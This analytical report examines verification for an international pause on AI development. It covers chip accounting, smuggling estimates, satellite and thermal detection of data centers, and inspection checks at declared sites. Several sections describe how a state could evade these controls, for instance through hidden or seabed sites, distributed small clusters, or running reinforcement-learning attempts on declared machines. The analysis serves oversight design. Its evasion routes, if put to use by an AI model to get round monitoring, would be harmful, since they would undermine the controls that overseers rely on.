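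The hidden project in Plan A's scenario would have about 1/200 of the compute that declared laboratories use for research. If speed is proportional to the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project would run at about 1/14 of their speed. If speed is proportional to compute itself, it would run at about 1/200. Under the AI Futures Project's own rule for an intelligence explosion, that ten times the compute gives about five times the speed, it would run at about 1/41.

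The next table shows how long such a project would take to close a six-month gap with a halted leader. The last column assumes that the project borrows at the same rate as the follower in the 100-unit example.

| How pace depends on compute | Project's pace | Own research only | With borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 1/14 | 7 years | 19 months |
| Fivefold for each tenfold | 1/41 | 20 years | 26 months |
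| Proportional | 1/200 | 100 years | 38 months |

Borrowing the leader's ideas makes a far bigger difference than the rule for compute. The last column is too pessimistic about how well an agreement would hold, because Gan's formula lets a follower absorb those ideas without any chips. A real project has to train models to use them. But the column for own research is too optimistic if laboratories must publish their algorithms, as they would under Plan A. A project with a modest hidden stock of chips might catch up with the frozen frontier in a few years.

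Going beyond the frontier is much harder because a secret project has no existing work left to borrow. At 1/14 speed, work that would take a declared laboratory a year takes 14 years, assuming research gets no faster along the way. The AI Futures Project therefore calculates that a secret project could catch up fairly soon but still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A government that fears being passed would set a much earlier deadline for detection than one that fears being dominated, even if they agreed on everything else.

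### AI as a hidden workforce

AI already does much of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. In surveys that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported a gain of about four times.

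Such gains could speed up further gains. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive, but they estimate the gain per point since coding agents arrived at about 9 percent. By their figures, an improvement that made algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would add about 6.5 points and multiply research effort by about 1.8, short of the 2.7 required for progress to keep accelerating. They call the calculation rough and note that the gain per point has been rising.

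The loop could be much stronger once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, and any value above 1 means that progress accelerates. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

A hidden project would go through the same acceleration more slowly. With half a million chips, about a fortieth of today's world stock, it would start at about a sixth of today's pace by the square-root rule, and the tenfold speed-up would take roughly nine years. It would take less time than that because today's pace surely comes from only part of the world's chips. If pace were instead proportional to compute, the speed-up would take about 60 years. Scarce chips therefore slow down an intelligence explosion as well as ordinary research, which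 supports keeping hidden stocks small.

AI would still help a cheater by reducing the number of people it needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. A site with a hundredth of those chips could run tens of thousands, more than the thousands of people leading companies employ. Running them would leave fewer chips for experiments, but fewer people would be able to defect or talk to journalists.

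How quickly a secret project could overtake a paused rival depends partly on how capable AI is when the pause begins. If AI can't yet do research on its own, the secret project must first develop AI that can. Plan A's long pause begins when AI matches top human experts, so a cheater would already have AI that could serve as a hidden research workforce.

### Whether declared compute should keep growing

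Plan A lets the declared stock of chips grow, partly so that declared laboratories can overtake a secret project once someone finds it. Suppose such a project has worked beyond the frozen frontier for two years when the other side's declared laboratories restart. If they have 200 times the project's compute, they progress 14 times as fast under the square-root rule and catch up in less than two months. If they have only ten times its compute, they progress about three times as fast and need 11 months, during which the cheater might use its lead.

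In Forethought's "dry tinder" critique, Tom Davidson objects that a cheater could use the same chips. Declared chips are spread across many companies' data centers, and a government could combine them without building a hidden site or smuggling any chips. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. By the AI Futures Project's rule, that would make research about three times as fast.

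Software would accumulate too. Under Plan A, an international body decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A cheater could start using all the banned methods at once. As chips spread, more companies and countries could do this too, and each might be tempted to move first for fear of the others. Davidson thinks a single project could reach superintelligence within a week.

Plan A would also make the two rivals more alike, which shortens the window in Gan's model. Forethought notes that by 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. The chips each country keeps in storage reflect the balance before the deal, which was 80 percent to 8. The American advantage thus falls from ten to one to less than two to one, and published algorithms remove most of any software lead. The rivals would then be close to the case where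 cooperation can start only if a breakout requires a long lead.

The one-week figure is the weakest part of the objection. A commenter on the Forethought post replies that more chips can't speed up some work, because researchers have to wait for one result before planning the next attempt. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, although cheaper ways of improving an existing model might avoid some of the wait. Berg and Ho add that very large runs need preliminary tests, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and effort than expected. If a year of research included two months of unavoidable waiting, speeding up everything else 25-fold would reduce the year to about ten weeks, compared with two weeks if all of it sped up. More compute could not bring it below two months. Even ten weeks would be far shorter than many of the response times considered so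 far.

Others share Forethought's interest in restricting chips instead. One participant in the AI Futures Project's forum discussion thinks heavy restrictions on compute supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale gives this some support, since researchers with fewer chips might also discover fewer improvements. But the same evidence supports Plan A, because methods that work only at large scale are of little use to a small hidden project.

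The choice depends on which kind of cheating governments can detect more easily. If they can account for nearly every chip but might miss the misuse of a declared data center for a week or two, a growing stock of declared chips is the greater danger. If they can watch declared sites almost continuously but may have lost track of a million chips, they have more reason to want a large declared stock in reserve.

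## How much AI hardware can be counted

A secret project with 200,000 chips would need much longer to overtake its rival than one with two million, so inspectors would want to know how many chips a state could have hidden. Compute accounting means tracking how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors would count existing chips once, when the agreement begins, then follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center.

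Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if new chips are tracked successfully, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only at the start, because no more can reach undeclared sites later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on counting chips than on finding secret data centers. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a cheater could use several small buildings instead of a conspicuous large one, but the chips come from very few factories.

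### Following new chips from the factory

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of fast memory, joined in one package. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does far more advanced packaging than any other company. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor.

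Inspectors at these companies' plants could see most of the world's new AI chips and check one plant's records against another's. If the memory makers shipped enough memory for a million chips and the packaging plants reported making 950,000, someone would have to account for the other 50,000 sets of memory.

Along with this tracking, Koopmanschap and Barten propose a default ban on moving chips outside the monitored system and a halt to production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think such a regime would be technically sufficient today. Because inspectors would follow each chip, it should keep working even if better algorithms let a cheater manage with fewer chips, although it would become easier to steal enough of them in transit. The proposal covers only specialized AI chips, so gaming chips and ordinary processors would not be counted.

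### China's own production

The choke points are weaker for chips made in China, where Huawei is the leading designer. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, works without extreme-ultraviolet machines and packs about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the AI industry, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia.

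Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 use a slower kind that a Chinese company probably supplies. The chips with Chinese memory are each about half as fast as an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s.

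Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and none from the three foreign memory companies, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. This is a small amount in a commercial race, but it is as much as the whole hidden project has in Plan A's scenario branch, and Huawei can make it in a year.

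An agreement would therefore need inspectors inside SMIC, Huawei and the Chinese memory companies. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and for some years, because it would have to be so large and complex. The greater risk is that a known factory makes more chips than it reports.

### What the public count includes

Epoch AI also has the best public census. Koopmanschap and Barten report 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

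The figures Koopmanschap and Barten give as chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each does 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so inspectors who counted physical chips would get a different number.

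The figures are also a year old, since Epoch AI's ownership data ends in December 2025. If Nvidia ships 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, the world's stock will exceed 43 million by the end of the year, even without new chips from Google, Amazon and other companies. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

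Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates chip ownership from revenue. Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch divides that revenue among companies, mainly using analysts' estimates, and converts the money into chips. This works reasonably well for big buyers, and five American companies own 71 percent of the total. The estimates show who owns the computing power, but not where the chips are or what they are doing.

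A small percentage error in such a count can leave enough hardware uncounted for a large project. The table applies three error rates to the stock at the end of 2025, the minimum stock expected at the end of 2026, and the 200 million H100-equivalents that Plan A assumes for 2029.

| Share missed | Of 20.2 million | Of 43 million | Of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 43,000 | 200,000 |
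| 1% | 202,000 | 430,000 | 2 million |
| 5% | 1 million | 2.2 million | 10 million |

Errors of 5 percent do happen. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data records that a bookkeeping mistake inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents until April 2026. Its *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data shows that the estimate for one Amazon chip fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figures. An inspector relying on the old estimate would have looked for about 1.1 million chips that never existed. A census can therefore create false suspicions as well as miss real chips.

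Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers, of which Huawei is the only Chinese one. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that other Chinese designers have supplied about 200,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 1 percent of Epoch's world total. Epoch also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. In a real census, inspectors would need to see the worn-out ones, because a state could otherwise report working chips as broken.

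Governments could count AI hardware much more accurately than Epoch, because much of the uncertainty comes from commercial secrecy. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. A government can order companies to answer that question and to hand over serial numbers and delivery records, though chip smugglers would be less likely to comply.

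### What smuggling does to the count

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips and said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

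Epoch made its estimate in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allowed for false allegations and undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but the ranges are wide. ChinaTalk's estimate isn't independent evidence, because both it and Epoch's second method built on earlier CNAS work.

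The greatest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption about smugglers can't serve as the detection probability for a secret AI project, because a state hiding chips it already has would not need to move them across a border or find buyers for them.

A chip count can show that hardware is unaccounted for without showing where it went, as in the disputed case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued servers at its sites equivalent to only about 86,000. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, though Megaspeed blocked some attempts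 to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Neither Nvidia nor the government has publicly established where the other 50,000 processors went.

Customs records offer a similar check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap suggests that the Malaysian figures are wrong, but it doesn't show which servers were involved.

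At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China. His acknowledgment came about two years after journalists found Chinese dealers openly selling the chips in 2024.

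### How much computing power China has

Smuggling is one of four sources that ChinaTalk adds together to estimate China's computing power. The figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges.

| Source | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
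| Chips abroad that Chinese users can reach remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

A secret project inside China could draw on the first three sources, which add up to about 1.8 million. Epoch's figures give almost the same sum, 1.12 million plus 660,000 smuggled, but the two totals are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took much of its data on legal purchases and Huawei from Epoch. China could not easily hide the chips abroad, because the countries whose data centers hold them could inspect them or cut off access.

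The range for the total is 3 million wide, twice Plan A's median estimate of what China could hide. If China declared 1.5 million H100-equivalents within the country, an American negotiator could not tell from public data whether the declaration was complete. The legal foreign purchases would be fairly easy to check, because the sellers are public companies. If the declaration were short by several hundred thousand, the missing chips would probably have been smuggled in or made in China.

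Nvidia's sales records include the chips that were later smuggled, so American investigators could in principle subtract the chips they can find from all those Nvidia made, and the remainder would include the smuggled ones. They have no such outside record for Huawei's chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Counting AI chips would be easier if they could report their own location. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. In one version, the chip answers messages from servers in known places and signs each answer with a secret digital key. No signal travels faster than light, so the time an answer takes limits how far the chip can be from the server.

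If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because light travels 3,000 kilometers in that time. That rules out mainland China. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. If Megaspeed's missing processors had replied to such messages, Nvidia could have known within days whether they were still in Southeast Asia.

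The method is less useful for checking a restraint agreement, under which many chips would lawfully be in China. Inspectors would have to distinguish a declared data center from a hidden one that might be 50 kilometers away. Light makes that round trip in a third of a millisecond, so ordinary delays in network equipment could hide the difference. Inspectors would probably need a trusted server at or next to every declared site.

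The secret key is the main weakness. If a state extracted it from a chip, an ordinary computer at the declared site could respond in the chip's place while the chip worked elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore predicts that chips would need better protection against tampering. Existing chips would need an additional processor, and Chinese manufacturers would have to build the feature into their chips. Smugglers already evade current controls. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

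When a chip stops responding, inspectors also can't tell from that alone whether it has been stolen, disconnected or worn out. If 5 percent of 20 million chips failed each year, a million would stop responding, and inspectors would have to see the remains of each one or accept some doubt about whether it had failed.

The low-tech alternative is to send inspectors to count the chips in each declared data center and leave cameras to check that none are removed. This could start immediately and works with any make of chip, but it requires access that governments are reluctant to grant. Neither method finds chips that never entered the system.

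### What a count contributes to deterrence

A good count of AI chips limits how large a secret project could be. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch did not assign to named companies, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is probably too high for any one state, since some of those chips must belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But it leaves out unreported Chinese production, and the stock of chips has doubled since the count.

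A limit on size also sets a minimum for the catch-up time. Under the square-root rule, cutting the possible hidden stock from a million to 250,000 would double the time a project needs for work it can't borrow, giving everyone else longer to find it.

A census may expose hidden chips at the start, but it doesn't show when a secret project will be found, and recounting declared chips every year won't reveal hidden ones that the first search missed. Suppose the census has a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden stock, and other methods then produce an average of 0.02 findings a month over a 12-month window. A state deciding whether to hide chips faces a 61 percent chance of being caught, well above the one-third threshold in the basic example. Once the census has missed the chips, the chance is only 21 percent, which is below the threshold, so starting the secret project becomes worthwhile.

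If the census finds undeclared chips, the state may also lose very little. It can blame poor records, add the chips to its declaration and stay in the agreement, whereas the deterrence formula treats discovery as the end of the deal. A government might therefore leave some chips undeclared just to keep the option of cheating later.

Investigators can sometimes correct an old count of AI hardware. Epoch notes that catching a repeat smuggler can expose earlier shipments, so one arrest may account for chips that disappeared years before. But investigators cannot choose when they will make such a discovery. In the case of Supermicro, a server company whose employees are accused of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, the public indictment came long after the government put a hold on shipments to the suspected front company.

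Until then, the original counting error remains and matters more each year. If the computing needed for a given task falls threefold a year, as the draft treaty assumes, 200,000 chips missed at the start could do after three years what would originally have taken 5.4 million, provided they all still worked.

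## What data-center monitoring can detect

Inspectors who miss some chips in the count may still find the building where those chips are running. At declared data centers, inspectors instead check that known chips are not training a forbidden model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before monitoring at declared sites does, as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violation takes. Small sites are hard to find, but inspectors at a declared site can monitor every chip, no matter how few a violator needs.

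### How the signs fade with size

The clearest outward sign of a data center is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but has to get rid of 10 megawatts (MW) of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building therefore looks odd in a satellite image.

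Smaller sites can use the same equipment as ordinary businesses do, and the smallest in the table fits into a 12-meter shipping container. The last column gives a 2023 estimate, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, of how many data centers worldwide are at least as large as each site listed. The estimate probably leaves out many Chinese and company-owned sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears | Known data centers |
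|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

These sizes apply to H100s, and newer chips do more computing with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, or about 8,400 for every 10 MW. For late 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or about 23,000 for every 10 MW. If satellites can find only sites above 10 MW, the computing power a site can hold while staying below that limit will nearly triple in two years.

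### How well satellites find data centers

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). The program's detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, since the sample contained no sites in that range.

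Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites were in the sample or the program's false-alarm rate, and both affect how much the result is worth. A perfect score on ten sites would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and a perfect score on 100 sites would raise that lower limit to 97 percent. A program that searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would leave analysts with 10,000 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW floor is based on this single analysis and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

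The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more doubtful, even about sites of 50 to 100 MW and above. It describes ordinary satellite photographs as poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look generic. A warehouse can have the same footprint and flat roof, and an analyst may have to look for loading bays to tell the difference. This is compatible with Clymer's result, because scoring a classifier requires already knowing which buildings are data centers, and searching a whole country for one is harder.

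Epoch AI has come closest to trying a search for hidden data centers. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, its map covered about three million H100-equivalents, or about 15 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by November 2025. The researchers usually started from news, rumors and existing databases, then used permits and satellite images to fill in details. They warn that they could miss many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

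The 15 percent is not the probability of detecting a secret site. A government could find more than a small team looking only for the largest sites. But most of the owners were not hiding, and many had announced their sites, whereas a state that builds in secret will leave fewer documents to start from.

Finding a building also doesn't show how much computing it holds. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans, but the real cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. For Colossus, a data center in Memphis owned by the American company xAI, this method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW.

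Satellite images also cannot show whether the computers inside a data center are being used for AI, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a statistical model that flags likely AI sites from public infrastructure data, but the model only produces a shortlist. Inspectors would have to go inside to confirm that a site is used for AI.

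### Catching a site while it is being built

Satellites are much better at tracking construction. The Federation of American Scientists reports that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. It used satellite images to follow one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Cleared ground was visible in May 2024, five months before the company announced the project. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished.

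A state that has to build a large new site gives its rival a year or more to notice before the chips start running. Nobody has published a monthly detection rate for this stage. At an illustrative rate of 0.05 detections a month, the rival would have about a 70 percent chance of discovering the site during two years of construction, before the first training run.

This advantage disappears if the state finishes the building before the agreement begins or puts its chips in an existing factory. The search then depends on what the site gives off while it is running.

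### Heat and electricity

Data centers run day and night, so they stay at a nearly constant temperature, which infrared satellites can measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this method feasible in less than a year. In December 2025 the company SatVu (2025) published a thermal satellite image of a large computing site in Texas, sharp enough to show objects 3.5 meters across. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of its satellites could photograph the same place up to 20 times a day.

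With more frequent images, monitors would notice sooner that a known building has started up. The images would do less to show whether it is an AI data center, because a bitcoin mine, like the one in SatVu's demonstration, also turns electricity into heat. SatVu has not published what share of unknown sites its satellites would find.

A data center is hard to identify from its steady power use in electricity records, because smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw nearly the same power day and night. The U.S. government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A steady load of 10 MW would hardly stand out among them.

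Power companies would also have to hand over their records, and a government hiding a data center could forbid that or power the site with its own generators. But aerial photographs can reveal generators. In spring 2025, they showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, where the company had permits for 15. A site that avoids the power grid may therefore be easier to see from above, which is a reason to use both power records and aerial photographs.

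Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspicious building than for finding one. They are most valuable at underground sites, where cameras show little, though the operator can dampen the vibrations. Monitoring internet traffic reveals even less, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building.

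### Sites designed to escape notice

All these estimates get worse if a state deliberately conceals its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They give no probability for either size and say it is highly uncertain what concealment could achieve.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is much smaller than the secret projects that worry Plan A's designers. A state would need five such sites to run 500,000. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, the rival would have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one. Splitting the same chips among 50 sites of 10,000 would reduce that risk only if each smaller site had less than about a 2 percent chance of discovery. Some secret projects may therefore be too large to hide safely, whether at one site or several.

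A state might try to hide a data center on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) study a hypothetical underwater site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need 150 to 200 MW, roughly 700 times the power used by the underwater data center Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. They think a state could deliver that power and cool the chips.

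Repairs would be much harder on the seabed. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix such problems by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but a seabed project would need either underwater repairs or an enormous amount of spare equipment.

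Satellites would probably miss such a site once it was running, because in most coastal waters its heat would raise the surface temperature by less than the natural variation. Microphones might detect it from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but they would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make a similar hum.

Building a seabed data center is easier to spot than running one. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cable required. Satellites can follow those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely choice than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where staff can reach the equipment. They expect sites on land to be easier to find once running but much easier to build unnoticed.

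### Training across many small sites

A cheating state might also avoid large sites altogether by placing thousands of small clusters in ordinary buildings and connecting them over the internet, with each training on a different part of the data. Each cluster could stay just within the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty forbids connecting clusters in this way, but an inspector who found one of them would see nothing illegal.

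MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also proposes requiring states to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Newer chips carry more memory, so an unregistered cluster could have fewer of them, only six at 192 gigabytes each.

MIRI simulated such networks by extending the results of published experiments to much larger scales. In the simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site to install and repair equipment. MIRI thinks that inspections, informants and an initial roundup of chips would make such a network highly unlikely to stay secret.

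MIRI gives no detection probability, but the chance of exposing at least one site rises with the number of sites. If, for example, each site has a one in 20,000 chance of exposure during the project, the chance that at least one is exposed is 18 percent with 4,000 sites and 63 percent with 20,000. More sites make the project easier to detect only if investigators can trace the rest of the network from one small, apparently legal cluster. MIRI expects that inspectors might find evidence of the connection, but nobody has tested how often they would succeed.

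### Telling training from permitted work

If an agreement requires the chips at a declared data center to stand idle, the operator cuts the power and inspectors check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, and it needs no new technology. Most proposals, however, let existing models keep serving customers, so inspectors have to distinguish that work from training.

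During ordinary training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, but when a finished model answers questions, most of what enters and leaves each server is text. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer examines how inspectors could use this difference. High-speed cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second between racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. A rack equivalent to about 100 H100s needs to receive only about 20 kilobytes a second to answer questions in text.

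Inspectors could limit each rack to sending data at 100 kilobytes a second. A 10-gigabyte update would take 28 hours to send, and a thousand of them would take more than three years. Clymer estimates that training a strong model takes at least thousands of updates, so this limit would stop training done in the usual way.

Yet Clymer thinks today's versions of these checks would hardly slow AI development, because some training needs much less communication. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. A state could have its declared machines make the attempts while a small hidden site did the rest of the training.

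Clymer assumes a hidden site with about 5 percent of a country's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Five percent of that is 90,000, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. A hidden site too small to win on its own could therefore make cheating at declared data centers much more productive.

### Re-running work, wiping memory and adding up the computing

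Clymer describes three stronger checks. In the first, devices on the cables record what enters and leaves each server. Inspectors pick some of the recorded questions at random, put them to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones. If the server was secretly running a different model, the answers should not match.

Small irregularities in the hardware can change an answer, so in current prototypes inspectors cannot explain about 1 percent of the output even at an honest site. A large violation would still be obvious. If a tenth of the output came from an undeclared model, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 100 unexplained ones instead of 10, and inspectors could detect the violation within a day. But forbidden work that stayed within the 1 percent could pass for ordinary error. Clymer wants the unexplained share to fall below 0.01 percent.

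The second check blocks forbidden training instead of detecting it. Inspectors make the chips fill their memory with random-looking data, then ask for pieces of it at short notice. A server that has kept something else in memory cannot answer correctly in time. The developer then reloads the approved model. At 100 kilobytes a second, an unapproved model of 3 gigabytes would take more than eight hours to load, so wiping the memory every few minutes would erase it before it finished loading.

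Wiping has to be extremely thorough. A rack might have 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a 1-gigabyte model would fit into 0.005 percent of that. Clymer doubts that inspectors could know a developer's hardware well enough to be sure that every part had been wiped.

For the third check, inspectors calculate how much computing or memory the declared work should have taken and compare it with what the site has. If the declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the site's capacity, little is left for undeclared work. The table gives Clymer's view of each method.

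| Method | Standard it must reach | Ready with a year's preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting data rates | Probably not enough alone | Yes |
| Re-running a sample of answers | Under 0.01% of output unexplained | Probably |
| Wiping memory | Every few minutes, more than 99.99% of memory | Perhaps impractical |
| Adding up computing or memory | Over 95% accounted for | Probably |

Clymer thinks that any one of the last three, if it met its standard, would make training impractical with today's methods, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it. When Clymer wrote, nobody had demonstrated a system that met any of these standards, though according to a later note, prototypes of some were expected within months. The estimate of at least a year depends on people doing most of the research. AI that could invent new training methods quickly might need much less time.

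No one has measured the detection probability of any of these checks. The delay before detection depends mostly on how inspectors schedule their work, since they could re-run answers daily or monthly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to make late checks trustworthy. Devices on every cable out of the data center would compute a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that passed. If inspectors later asked to see some of it, the operator could not substitute a harmless version, because the fingerprint would not match.

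### Checking without seeing the model

One reader of Clymer's post objected that re-running answers seems to require giving the rival a copy of the model. Clymer replied that researchers are trying to split models into two parts. The developer would share the larger part, which is useless on its own, and inspectors would re-run only the small private part without learning what the whole model does.

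A fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the data. When inspectors ask for the original data, it goes to a jointly trusted facility like the one Harack and colleagues propose. Their system would take a few years to build, so Clymer's methods might be used first and replaced by stronger ones during the agreement.

### Data that bypasses the monitors

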